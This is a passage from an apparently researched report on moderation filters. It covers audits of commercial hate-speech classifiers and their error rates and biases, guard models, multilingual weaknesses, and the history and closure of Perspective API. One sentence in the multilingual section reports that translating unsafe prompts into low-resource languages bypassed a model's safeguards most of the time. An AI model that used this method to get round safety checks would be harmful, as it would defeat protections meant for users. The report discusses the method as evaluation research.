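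Respondents were more likely to intend to use a toolkit if they expected it to work well or if using one was already a habit. Habit also predicted whether they reported using one. The other factors in the questionnaire, including ease of use, pressure from colleagues and support from the employer, had no significant effect.

The finding on ease is surprising, since convenience is the main selling point of a bundled tool. It may partly reflect the sample, because the researchers gave priority to people who already knew fairness toolkits well and so had got past the difficult first steps. In the 2022 sessions, where everyone was a beginner, several participants went straight to the quickest tutorial.

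The finding on habit is partly circular, because people who regularly use a toolkit will report that they use it. It fits the idea of lock-in, but a one-time survey can't show whether these people would refuse to switch to a better tool.

Code provides a check on what people report. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that used any of 20 Python libraries for fairness, privacy, explanation or security. They found 215 repositories and kept 85 after setting a minimum level of activity to exclude tutorials and student assignments.

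In those 85 projects, the researchers counted 5,733 places where the code called a function related to one of these aims. Privacy accounted for 5,120 of them (89.3%) and fairness for 118 (2.1%). The fairness figure is small given that fairness toolkits have had hundreds of thousands of downloads.

Part of the explanation is that downloads and function calls are both poor measures of use. The number of calls depends on how a library works. A project might call a privacy library throughout its training code, while a team could check fairness before every release with a single line. The 118 calls could represent quite a lot of testing, but they could also include code that nobody runs any more.

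Foalem and colleagues also found that the projects' developers didn't log fairness metrics, so a later auditor might be unable to tell whether a model had passed a test or whether anyone had run it. In a separate sample of 382 bug reports and other issues from machine-learning projects, only 31 discussed fairness, privacy, explanation or security. The team emailed a survey to 2,735 contributors to the 85 projects and received 22 replies, more than half of them from researchers.

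This seems to contradict Deng and colleagues' review, which describes wider adoption of toolkits since 2023. Both could be right, because companies usually keep their product code private, and a bank that tests its loan model with Fairlearn has no reason to publish the result. A bias report started from a cloud provider's web page may leave no code to find. Researchers also often recruited interviewees with an interest in responsible AI, who are more likely than other developers to use a toolkit.

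The toolkits have become modestly more popular on GitHub. AI Fairness 360 had about 1,600 stars in the 2022 study by Deng and colleagues and 2,008 in the later count by Foalem and colleagues, while Fairlearn went from about 1,200 to 1,547. A star works like a public bookmark, so these counts indicate interest in the software, not how many people run it.

None of the 20 libraries is a content filter, a moderation endpoint or a guard model. Researchers could run a similar search for projects that call OpenAI's moderation endpoint or download Llama Guard, since a developer has to write code to use either one. This wouldn't work for Microsoft's default filters. Keeping them requires no code, so a project's code looks the same whether its developer chose the filters deliberately or has never heard of them.

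## Audits: how well commercial moderation services perform

Interviews and code searches can show whether teams use a filter, but not how often it is wrong. Researchers independent of the vendor can measure that with a systematic test, called an audit. Audits are good evidence of a service's error rates on the texts tested at the time, but weaker evidence of how it performs in a live product, where the messages differ and harmful ones are usually much rarer.

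### How a black-box audit works

In a black-box audit, researchers can send text to a service and read its scores but can't inspect the model behind them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) used more than five million queries to audit five commercial services this way: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend.

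The team first sent each service messages already labeled hateful or acceptable and compared its verdicts with the labels. Because the services return several scores per message, the team picked the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them.

The next test swapped identity words. The researchers made 34 word pairs, such as "gay" and "straight", and compared sentences that differed only in that word. If "Being gay is great" gets a higher hate score than "Being straight is great", the identity word caused the difference. They ran this test on 25,738 sentence pairs from simple templates and 9,190 adapted from real posts.

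Finally, the team used a method called SHAP to estimate which words had caused the wrong verdicts. SHAP hides different combinations of words and measures how the score changes. Suppose a service gives "gay teacher" a score of 0.6. With only "gay" visible the score is 0.5, and with only "teacher" visible, or neither word, it is 0.1. Revealing "gay" therefore adds 0.4 when "teacher" is hidden and 0.5 when it is visible, an average of 0.45. The same calculation gives "teacher" 0.05, and the two contributions add up to the total rise of 0.5. An 18-word sentence has 262,144 such combinations, so the method can require many queries. The team applied it only to wrongly classified messages from two datasets, which still took more than a million queries.

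### Error rates of the five services

Hartmann and colleagues used four datasets. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written text, much of it implicit hate, which conveys contempt without slurs. One example is the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. Civil Comments contains longer comments by real people, and HateXplain contains short posts with more explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts that rely on stereotypes. The table gives the results for the first three.

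| Service | ToxiGen: wrongly flagged | ToxiGen: missed | Civil Comments: wrongly flagged | Civil Comments: missed | HateXplain: wrongly flagged | HateXplain: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | omitted | omitted | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
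| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

OpenAI's ToxiGen results are left out because the published figures contradict each other. Half of the ToxiGen messages were hateful, so the stated error rates imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the same row gives 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier audit of four of the services, gives different error rates for this test, but those don't match the reported accuracy either.

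Implicit hate was the main weakness. Perspective almost never flagged acceptable messages in ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. It also missed 55% of the hateful posts in SBIC, a human-written dataset, while Amazon missed 25%.

Amazon's good results on Civil Comments may overstate how well its service performs. In the 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had trained the service on the same data. Perspective may have had a similar advantage, because its maker, Jigsaw, also published Civil Comments.

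Google's false positive rates are so high that the test needs checking. Its service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen messages about Jewish people, although half were acceptable. Google also scores text for sensitive topics such as religion, health and politics, and the researchers list those topics among Google's categories. A neutral sentence about Judaism should get a high religion score, but an audit that counted that score as a hate verdict would record a false positive. The researchers say the result held with other sets of categories, though in 2024 they couldn't entirely rule out an error on their side.

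### What the error rates mean when hate is rare

About half the messages in these tests were hateful, a much higher share than most products see. Suppose Amazon's service had the same error rates as on Civil Comments, but only 1% of 100,000 messages were hateful. It would catch 919 of the 1,000 hateful messages and miss 81. It would also flag 7,425 of the 99,000 acceptable ones, so only about 11% of the messages it flagged would be hateful.

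| Share of messages that are hateful | Hateful messages caught | Acceptable messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,950 | 3,750 | 92% |
| 10% | 9,190 | 6,750 | 58% |
| 1% | 919 | 7,425 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 7,493 | 1% |

The classifier is equally accurate on each kind of message in every row. Only the traffic changes.

The rarity of hateful messages can also change which service is the better choice. On the balanced test, Amazon classified 92.2% of the comments correctly and Perspective 87.8%. If only 1% of messages were hateful, Perspective would miss 128 more hateful messages than Amazon but wrongly flag 4,158 fewer acceptable ones. Amazon would then be the better choice only if missing one hateful message were worse than wrongly flagging about 32 acceptable ones.

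A team could also use no filter at all, which would produce 1,000 errors, all of them misses, compared with 7,506 for Amazon's service. A threat that reaches its target is usually worse than a wrongly flagged complaint, so counting every error equally would unduly favour switching the filter off. Amazon's service wrongly flags about eight messages for each hateful one it catches. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the message to a human moderator, but many companies would find it unacceptable if a flag blocked a paying customer without explanation.

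### Why one threshold cannot suit all traffic

Some of the misses were due to the threshold rather than the classifier's ability to recognise hate. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 83%, meaning it scored a randomly chosen hateful message higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one about 83% of the time. Most of the hateful messages still scored below its threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

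Moving the threshold doesn't always help. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52%, barely better than chance, so a different threshold would mostly trade false positives for false negatives, or the reverse.

A vendor that presets a threshold has to guess what its customers' traffic looks like. A low threshold may suit a forum with frequent coded abuse and human moderators to review the flags. For a furniture shop, where hateful messages are rare and a flag might block a customer, the same threshold would mostly flag acceptable messages.

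Hartmann and colleagues call on vendors to recommend thresholds for specific uses and to warn customers about known weaknesses. Of the five services, only Perspective came with detailed advice, such as that a comment scoring 0.9 isn't necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.7, because the score measures likelihood. Google told customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". OpenAI suggested splitting long texts into chunks of under 2,000 characters but didn't explain what to do if only one chunk is flagged.

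Better guidance would take vendors little effort. It would help teams that now accept a preset because they have no other basis for choosing, though they would still need to test the preset on their own messages.

### Identity words, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

In the word swaps, all five services tended to give sentences about LGBTQIA+ people higher hate scores than the same sentences about straight people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". A gap of 0.24 could raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, which is over a threshold of 0.5.

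Other gaps were smaller or varied between services. Amazon's service gave higher scores to acceptable sentences when they mentioned Muslims or Jews, while OpenAI's showed the least bias overall. Words for Latino people often got lower scores than "white". Lower scores make harmless messages less likely to be flagged, but they may also cause services to miss hateful ones. The audit found that several services often missed hate against Latino and Asian people.

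The SHAP results show the same pattern. "Gay" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's endpoint flagging acceptable ToxiGen messages, and 26 of the 50 most influential words for Google were identity terms. Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful messages pass. Training data could explain the effect of identity words. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the audit's neutral identity words had a hate label, so a classifier trained on similar posts could learn to associate the word itself with hate.

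Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged messages and 1,086 missed ones. Counter-speech, which criticises hateful statements and often quotes them, made up between 6% and 9% of each service's wrong flags. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, made up 10% for OpenAI, 6% for Amazon and 4% for Microsoft. Neutral mentions of a group often made up a larger share, including 27% of Microsoft's wrong flags.

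These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. Measuring that would also require counting the counter-speech that each service correctly allowed. None of Perspective's wrong flags in the sample involved reclaimed slurs, but this is not good evidence that Perspective handles them correctly, because 23% of its wrong flags involved slurs or swearing in other harmless contexts.

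The results by group also depend on the dataset. In a ranking test on ToxiGen, Microsoft's service scored 49% for messages about LGBTQIA+ people, no better than chance, and 71% for messages about women. On HateXplain, the two scores were 75% and 76%. Some groups had few examples (ToxiGen had only 202 messages about women), so small differences between groups may mean little.

This could seriously affect a support forum for gay teenagers. Its members would use the words that raise the scores, and when asking for advice they might quote insults they had received. A filter meant to protect them could block those posts while allowing a politely worded attack.

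### How much disputed labels matter

An audit measures how often a service's decisions differ from the audit's labels, and some of those labels are questionable. The two researchers thought that 7% to 12% of the messages each service missed weren't hateful, and they were unsure about another 12% to 18%. They also disagreed with each other at times, with an agreement score of about 0.6, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

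Correcting the labels would improve the worst results only slightly. The researchers disputed the labels on 11% of the messages Perspective missed. If the same share of its ToxiGen misses were acceptable messages, its miss rate on ToxiGen would fall from 75% to 73%. Label errors matter more when two services have similar results.

Differences in definitions can also create false errors. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on comments from German newspapers, notes that OpenAI's categories include self-harm, which falls outside the paper's own definition of hate speech. A correct self-harm flag would therefore look like a mistake in any test that counts only hate speech.

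The services also disagree with one another. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same invented sentences, each combining "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase. According to their university's Annenberg School for Communication, Mistral's moderation endpoint was the most likely to flag a sentence. Verdicts were more consistent for race, gender and sexual orientation than for class or education, possibly because many written policies leave education off their lists of protected groups. A company that switches vendors could therefore change what its users may say even if its own rules stay the same.

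### Which of the audited services have changed

Hartmann and colleagues ran their queries between March and August 2024, and several of the services have changed since. Microsoft had already deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Its successor, Azure AI Content Safety, rates severity and supports many languages, while the older service's AI classifiers gave yes-or-no verdicts and worked only in English, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. The audit's Microsoft figures therefore shouldn't be used to judge the filters in Foundry.

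OpenAI's older text-only moderation models are also gone, and its *Deprecations* page lists omni-moderation as their replacement. Perspective API, which many researchers have used to measure toxicity, will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

The other two services have changed less visibly. In 2026, AWS's *DetectToxicContent* still documented Comprehend's toxicity scores, although AWS had closed a related feature for checking prompts to new customers. Google Cloud's developer reference page *Method* shows that the text moderation service has a second model version but still uses the first by default. Neither page shows whether the vendor has updated its models under the same names.

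OpenAI says it has tried to reduce the bias toward identity words. It used templates to generate training sentences, which were hateful if the target was a real group and safe if it was an object, such as a "black blanket". Adding 69,000 artificial examples to the training data for an earlier version of the model raised its AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, and OpenAI reports that this reduced bias "to some degree". The template sentences train a model to distinguish insults by their target. They may help less with a friendly sentence that contains the word "gay", and only repeating the word-swap test would show whether that problem remains.

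### Tests of current filters and guard models

More recent tests tend to be narrower, but they include the filters cloud customers use now. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on acceptable questions connected with the EU's AI Act. On average, Azure AI Content Safety wrongly flagged 0.2% of them and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails 28%. Bedrock's rate ranged from 0% to 94% across the 27 groups of questions.

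Microsoft's low figure doesn't show whether its filter catches harmful questions. The filter's four harm categories don't cover most of the subjects in the AI Act, so it might also let through harmful questions about them. Bedrock customers choose how strict each filter is, so other settings could give quite different rates.

Guard models show the same trade-off. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four of them on six English benchmarks, each with about 200 examples split evenly between harmful and acceptable. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful examples and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and many of the examples it missed fall outside that policy. A developer who uses it as a general safety filter would still be unprotected against such content.

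All four guard models wrongly flagged a smaller share of acceptable examples than the six general-purpose models did on average (about 33%). The general-purpose models varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of acceptable examples, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. These figures cover all seven benchmarks in the study, including one on everyday morality that Hu left out of the guard comparison. In some cases, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed whether a model made more wrongful flags or more misses. A team that uses a small general-purpose model for moderation should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use.

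Hu also tested a compromise between automatic filtering and full human review, in which a person reviews the examples the model is least confident about. Sending the least confident half to a person cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B. For OLMo, the rate fell only from about 32% to 25%, because that model was often confident when it was wrong. This approach helps only if the model's confidence scores separate doubtful cases from clear ones, and a business with no moderators can't use it.

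### Languages other than English

The 2024 queries were all in English. Tests in other languages mostly find weaker protection, though how much weaker depends on how the makers trained the tool.

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 safety tools on Singlish (a Singaporean form of English that mixes in words from other local languages), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The tools included Bedrock Guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety, Google's Model Armor and OpenAI's endpoint. Performance dropped considerably across the localised languages.

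The team made their benchmark deliberately hard by using language models to search for Singlish messages that five tools, including the Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI services, classified wrongly. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any tool that the team didn't use in this search. About 77% of the examples are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would be right that often. Language models also assigned the labels by majority vote, although the team checked their judgement against that of six human experts. The results are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often a Singaporean company's filter would fail.

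The difference between severity and probability also affects comparisons of services across languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers seven Southeast Asian languages and converts each service's output to a scale from 0 to 1. Microsoft's severity level 2 becomes 0.286, while OpenAI's scores, which express confidence, stay the same. A mild insult that Microsoft's classifier recognises with certainty can therefore look like an uncertain detection.

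Guard models have similar gaps. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the makers of Qwen3Guard report coverage of 119 languages. But in tests by the makers of a competing model, reported in *SingGuard* (2026), one Qwen3Guard version had an F1 score of 0.84 on one multilingual set and only 0.52 on real toxic prompts in several languages. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful messages caught. *SingGuard* also warns that several models flag too little in languages other than English. Such a model rarely flags a message wrongly, so its accuracy can look respectable even when it misses most harmful messages.

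Training a model for the languages it will moderate seems to help. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model whose F1 score on prompts was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 across ten Indian languages. The model's makers produced these results themselves, so an independent test might find a wider gap.

The model behind the filter may also have weaker safeguards in the same language. In 2023, researchers translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data and bypassed a widely used model's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. Newer models seem to have narrowed the gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest.

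### From a benchmark to live traffic

Benchmarks differ from live traffic in more than the share of harmful messages. For their overall results on ToxiGen and Civil Comments, Hartmann and colleagues kept only messages on which all the annotators had agreed, which removed many of the ambiguous cases that a real filter has to classify. The services also classified each message without the surrounding conversation, which might show that it was a joke between friends or continued an earlier threat. On a live service, people can also keep rewording a message until it passes the filter.

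The furniture shop could learn more from its own messages, starting with AWS's detect mode, which records flags without blocking anything. If staff read 200 flagged messages, they would get a fairly good estimate of what share of the flags are correct.

Misses are much harder to find. At Amazon's Civil Comments rates, with 1% of messages hateful, the 91,656 unflagged messages would contain 81 misses, so staff who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find about one. They could find more by reading messages that scored just below the threshold, but a politely worded attack might score close to zero, and the shop would probably hear about it only if someone complained.

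## Perspective API: a case of a convenient tool becoming the standard

Perspective became a standard way for researchers to measure toxic language, even though it missed three quarters of the hateful messages in one audit test. Google's Jigsaw unit, which made the tool, will close it at the end of 2026. The history of a single tool is good evidence of how a standard forms and why people keep it, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because researchers tend to write such histories about tools that caused trouble.

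### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can commit everyone to one such technology, even if another would have served them better. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the example of an island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once a large enough majority happens to use one side, every new driver has a reason to use it too.

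Suppose there are two tools, A and B, and two equally common kinds of user. One kind values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other values B at 10 and A at 8. Each user who adopts a tool adds 0.5 to its value for later users. Users arrive one at a time in random order, choose the tool that is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

If *a* people have adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, a user who naturally prefers B will choose A when

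8 + 0.5*a* > 10 + 0.5*b*

which is the same as *a* − *b* > 4. The table shows this user's choice when B has ten adopters and is therefore worth 15.

| Adopters of A | A's lead | Value of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 13 | B |
| 12 | 2 | 14 | B |
| 14 | 4 | 15 | Either |
| 15 | 5 | 15.5 | A |
| 30 | 20 | 23 | A |

Once A leads by more than four adopters, everyone chooses A. Each new adopter then increases the lead, so B never recovers. The same happens in reverse if B gets ahead.

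Before that point, each new user raises or lowers the lead by one, depending on which tool they prefer. If users for whom the two tools tie keep their natural preference, one tool wins after 25 users on average. If the first three users happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%.

Lock-in also becomes harder to reverse over time. When A leads by five, the next user who prefers B would need an extra benefit of just over 0.5 to choose it. When A leads by 20, that user would need a benefit of more than 8.

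### When lock-in is harmful

In that example neither tool is better overall, so it matters little which one wins. Another of Arthur's examples has a worse outcome. The first adopter gets a benefit of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B would be the better tool if more than 30 people used it. B never gets that many users because everyone chooses A.

*Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) objects that this is an avoidable mistake only if people knew of a better option and could feasibly have switched to it. An early choice can last for decades without doing harm. People can also regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew at the time.

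They argue that avoidable lock-in should be rare. If users know that B will be better once many people use it, and they expect many people to want such a tool, they can all choose B from the start. If only B's owner knows, the owner can offer it cheaply to early users and make the money back later. If nobody knows, the lock-in could not have been avoided.

Liebowitz and Margolis's main example is the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. They found that the two were technically very similar, except that VHS cassettes held more tape and could record for longer. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, so they had a good reason to choose VHS, despite Betamax's reputation as the better format.

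The argument about owners is less convincing for a free research tool, because a company that builds a better toxicity classifier may have no way to earn back the cost of persuading researchers to switch. But anyone who claims that Perspective caused harmful lock-in should still be able to name a better option that its users could have had.

### Why Perspective spread

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a study of Perspective's rise and closure, gives several reasons for the tool's success. It was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Researchers could send it text without preparing it first. Jigsaw also published more documentation than most vendors, and the names of Google, Wikimedia and The New York Times made the tool credible.

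The timing also helped. Perspective came out in 2017, after several prominent harassment campaigns. That same year, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, which increased demand for automated checks.

On 8 February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. Its users included The New York Times, Vox Media and the comment service Disqus, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. The article also mentioned studies that had found racial and ethnic biases. Two months later, on a Google blog, Martinez and Ahn (2021) recommended Perspective to Android developers as one of several free safety tools.

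Researchers had another reason to choose Perspective once others were using it. RealToxicityPrompts, a popular dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text, came with Perspective scores, and Stanford's HELM test suite used Perspective to grade models. Anyone who wanted to compare a new model with published results needed scores from the same tool. In Arthur's model, each earlier adopter adds this benefit for later ones.

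Publishers benefited less than researchers from others using the same tool, because a newspaper can moderate its comments well with a different tool from its competitors. They did get some benefit from other users, since Jigsaw stored submitted comments by default and accepted corrections to scores (Rieder and Skop, 2021, *The fabrics of machine moderation*). Lock-in was therefore probably stronger in research than in moderation.

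### What 241 papers did with it

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing Perspective with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in social science research | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective or its use | 18 |

In 140 of these papers (58%), Perspective was a measurement tool. Errors in its scores could therefore cause errors in findings about online debate or in models' safety scores.

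The 241 papers are not a complete list. The team couldn't get the full text of 57 candidates, and it found 12 of the papers only by tracing where datasets had come from. One researcher sorted the papers by use. A language model checked this work and agreed 80% of the time, and the researcher then reviewed the disagreements. The survey didn't count papers that measured toxicity in other ways, so it doesn't show Perspective's share of the field.

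### A vague definition and missing context

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The people who labelled the training data had a looser instruction, quoted by Rieder and Skop, which covered comments that were rude "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". A rude joke that kept everyone talking would be toxic under the instruction but not under the public definition.

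Toxic comments don't always drive people away, either. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds.

Because the definition was so loose, researchers could easily use the toxicity score to measure something else. Some used it to measure hate speech or political incivility without explaining why it would suit that purpose. Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a study that relied on those scores would have measured incivility very poorly.

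Like the other services in the audits, Perspective scored each text without the surrounding conversation, and the people who labelled its training comments had not seen the conversation either. Talas and Hutchings (2023) found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A long post that became abusive in its last paragraph could therefore be scored as harmless.

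The scores were also hard to interpret. Jigsaw adjusted them using a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that collection, it would mean only about a 4% chance on a site where the comments were similar but just 1% were toxic.

### What happened when researchers rescored old text

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and told users that it couldn't announce every update. Users couldn't call an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affected published results by scoring old text with the current version.

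Pozzobon and colleagues started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, with toxicity scores from September 2020 or earlier. When they rescored the openings in February 2023, the number above the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% drop, but the two counts give 46%.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for the opening "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose for about 230 openings, with the largest increases for text containing slurs or swearing that the older version had missed.

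But a better classifier can still make comparisons less reliable if some scores come from the old version. The team rescored text from UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic that other researchers had published only months earlier. The text had not changed, but its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A new method could therefore look almost ten points better than UDDIA just because its makers had scored it later.

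Old labels on the prompts caused a less obvious problem. Researchers often report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they keep the 2020 labels, the "toxic" group includes the sentence about the football club, which a model is unlikely to continue with abuse. Models then appear safer than they would if researchers had rescored the prompts too.

HELM was only about six months old when the team rescored its 37 models in April 2023. HELM's main measure of toxicity is the share of a model's replies that Perspective scores as toxic. That share changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, although its share of toxic replies fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

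The least toxic models barely changed rank, so a company choosing from among them would probably have made the same choice, but a researcher comparing lower-ranked models could have reached the wrong conclusion. Evaluation harnesses reduce this risk by giving each test a version number, which Perspective's users didn't have.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore them whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore all the earlier models too. A company that relies on a hosted filter could similarly send it the same few hundred messages every month and compare the results.

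### How one tool filtered, labelled and graded

Perspective's errors could also reinforce one another because developers used it at several stages of building a language model. Hartmann and colleagues describe a three-step cycle.

1. Developers scored the text they had collected for training and removed whatever Perspective flagged. Google and DeepMind reported doing this.
2. Researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train other classifiers and methods for making models less toxic.
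3. Researchers then used Perspective, or a benchmark it had labelled, to grade the results.

In early tests of its Perspective tool, Jigsaw found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. If a developer filters training data with a tool like that, the model is trained on fewer ordinary sentences by and about gay people, and may then write about them less often or less well. Evaluating the model with Perspective wouldn't reveal this problem, because a model that avoids the subject gets a low toxicity score. A method trained on Perspective's labels could also learn to avoid such sentences, which would improve its score.

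Human readers could avoid this circularity by judging some of the replies, and a classifier trained on different data might help. But Perspective was used partly because grading so many replies by hand is expensive and reading toxic text all day can harm the people who do it.

The circle is plausible, and each step has documented examples, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured the combined effect. To measure it, researchers could train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compare Perspective's scores for the models' replies with ratings from people in the affected groups. If the filtered model did better on Perspective's scores but not on the people's ratings, the circle would be hiding a real loss.

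Newer tools could create the same problem. A developer might use Llama Guard to filter a model's training data and then test the model on a benchmark that uses Llama Guard as the judge.

### The closure and the archive

In 2021, Rieder and Skop asked what would happen if Google stopped Perspective API. According to the closure notice, the service will end on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a standalone tool. It stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

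After that date, nobody will be able to follow the advice to rescore old text with Perspective before comparing it with new results. A researcher who wants to compare a 2027 model with an older one that has a published Perspective score will have to score both models' replies with a different tool, which is possible only if the older model's replies are still available.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, through Perspective to preserve its scores, and published the results for 5.9 million pieces of text. They released the scores and record numbers without the text, so users have to get it from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

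The archive lets researchers check how closely a new classifier agrees with the 2026 version of Perspective. It can't score new text, and it doesn't recover the versions used in papers from 2020 or 2023. The team advises using the archive only for historical comparison. For new work, the team recommends human labels where possible, or clearly versioned classifiers that researchers can download.

Website owners, by contrast, mostly want to keep moderating. Discourse, which makes forum software, had an official plugin that used Perspective to warn people before they posted something toxic and to flag posts for moderators. Its staff are now moving customers to language models that come with its hosting plans. One staff member said these models can do everything the plugin did and adapt to each community.

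At least one forum owner was less satisfied, writing that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their community and that they had no toxicity tool apart from Perspective. Staff suggested a newer version of Gemini. This is only one company's support forum, but it shows that a moderator can replace Perspective fairly easily if a supplier bundles something else. Customers who switch are again using a tool their supplier chose.

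### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools. They propose ten requirements, each based on a problem with Perspective.

| Requirement | What the successor should do | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each release a version that researchers can cite | Unannounced retraining |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that definition stops applying | Vague definition |
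| Context | Accept the speaker, the target and earlier messages as input | Text scored in isolation |
| Uncertainty | Show how much people agree about a text | Scores based on an artificial mix of comments |
| Languages | Report performance for each language | Uneven performance |
| Independence | Stay open source, free of any one company and separate from what it grades | One owner and circular grading |
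| Transparency | Publish the model, training data and labelling instructions | Biases that outsiders couldn't trace |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and record disagreements | Disagreements averaged away |
| Accountability | Publish independent audits and the resulting fixes | Undetected errors |
| Sustainability | Get funding from several institutions | Dependence on Google |

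Some of these requirements conflict. To assess a message in context, the tool would need information about its author and recipient, which means collecting more personal data about people who may already be targets of abuse. Publishing details about the labellers raises a similar privacy problem.

Funding is also difficult. Language changes, so someone would have to keep retesting the tool for years, but research grants usually end much sooner. The researchers want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding, but they don't estimate the cost.

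### How current tools compare

Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid in the sense they propose. They based this mainly on documentation and didn't test any tools against the ten requirements.

They think OpenAI's moderation endpoint repeats the original problem, because it is free and OpenAI controls its categories and updates. This seems slightly too harsh on reproducibility, since developers can pin a dated version of the endpoint for as long as OpenAI keeps it running, an option Perspective never offered.

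Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma do somewhat better in their view, because users can write their own policy. But researchers rarely record prompt versions carefully, so two papers could both report "Llama Guard scores" that measure different things.

That problem is easier to fix than Perspective's. A researcher can download a guard model, keep a copy, and publish the exact prompt and settings. Others can then repeat the measurement even if Meta or Google stops supporting the model. The scores could still be a poor measure of toxicity.

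Researchers can also download Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, so nobody can shut it down. But its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and shares some of Perspective's flaws. It covers seven languages, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent.

### Was it harmful lock-in?

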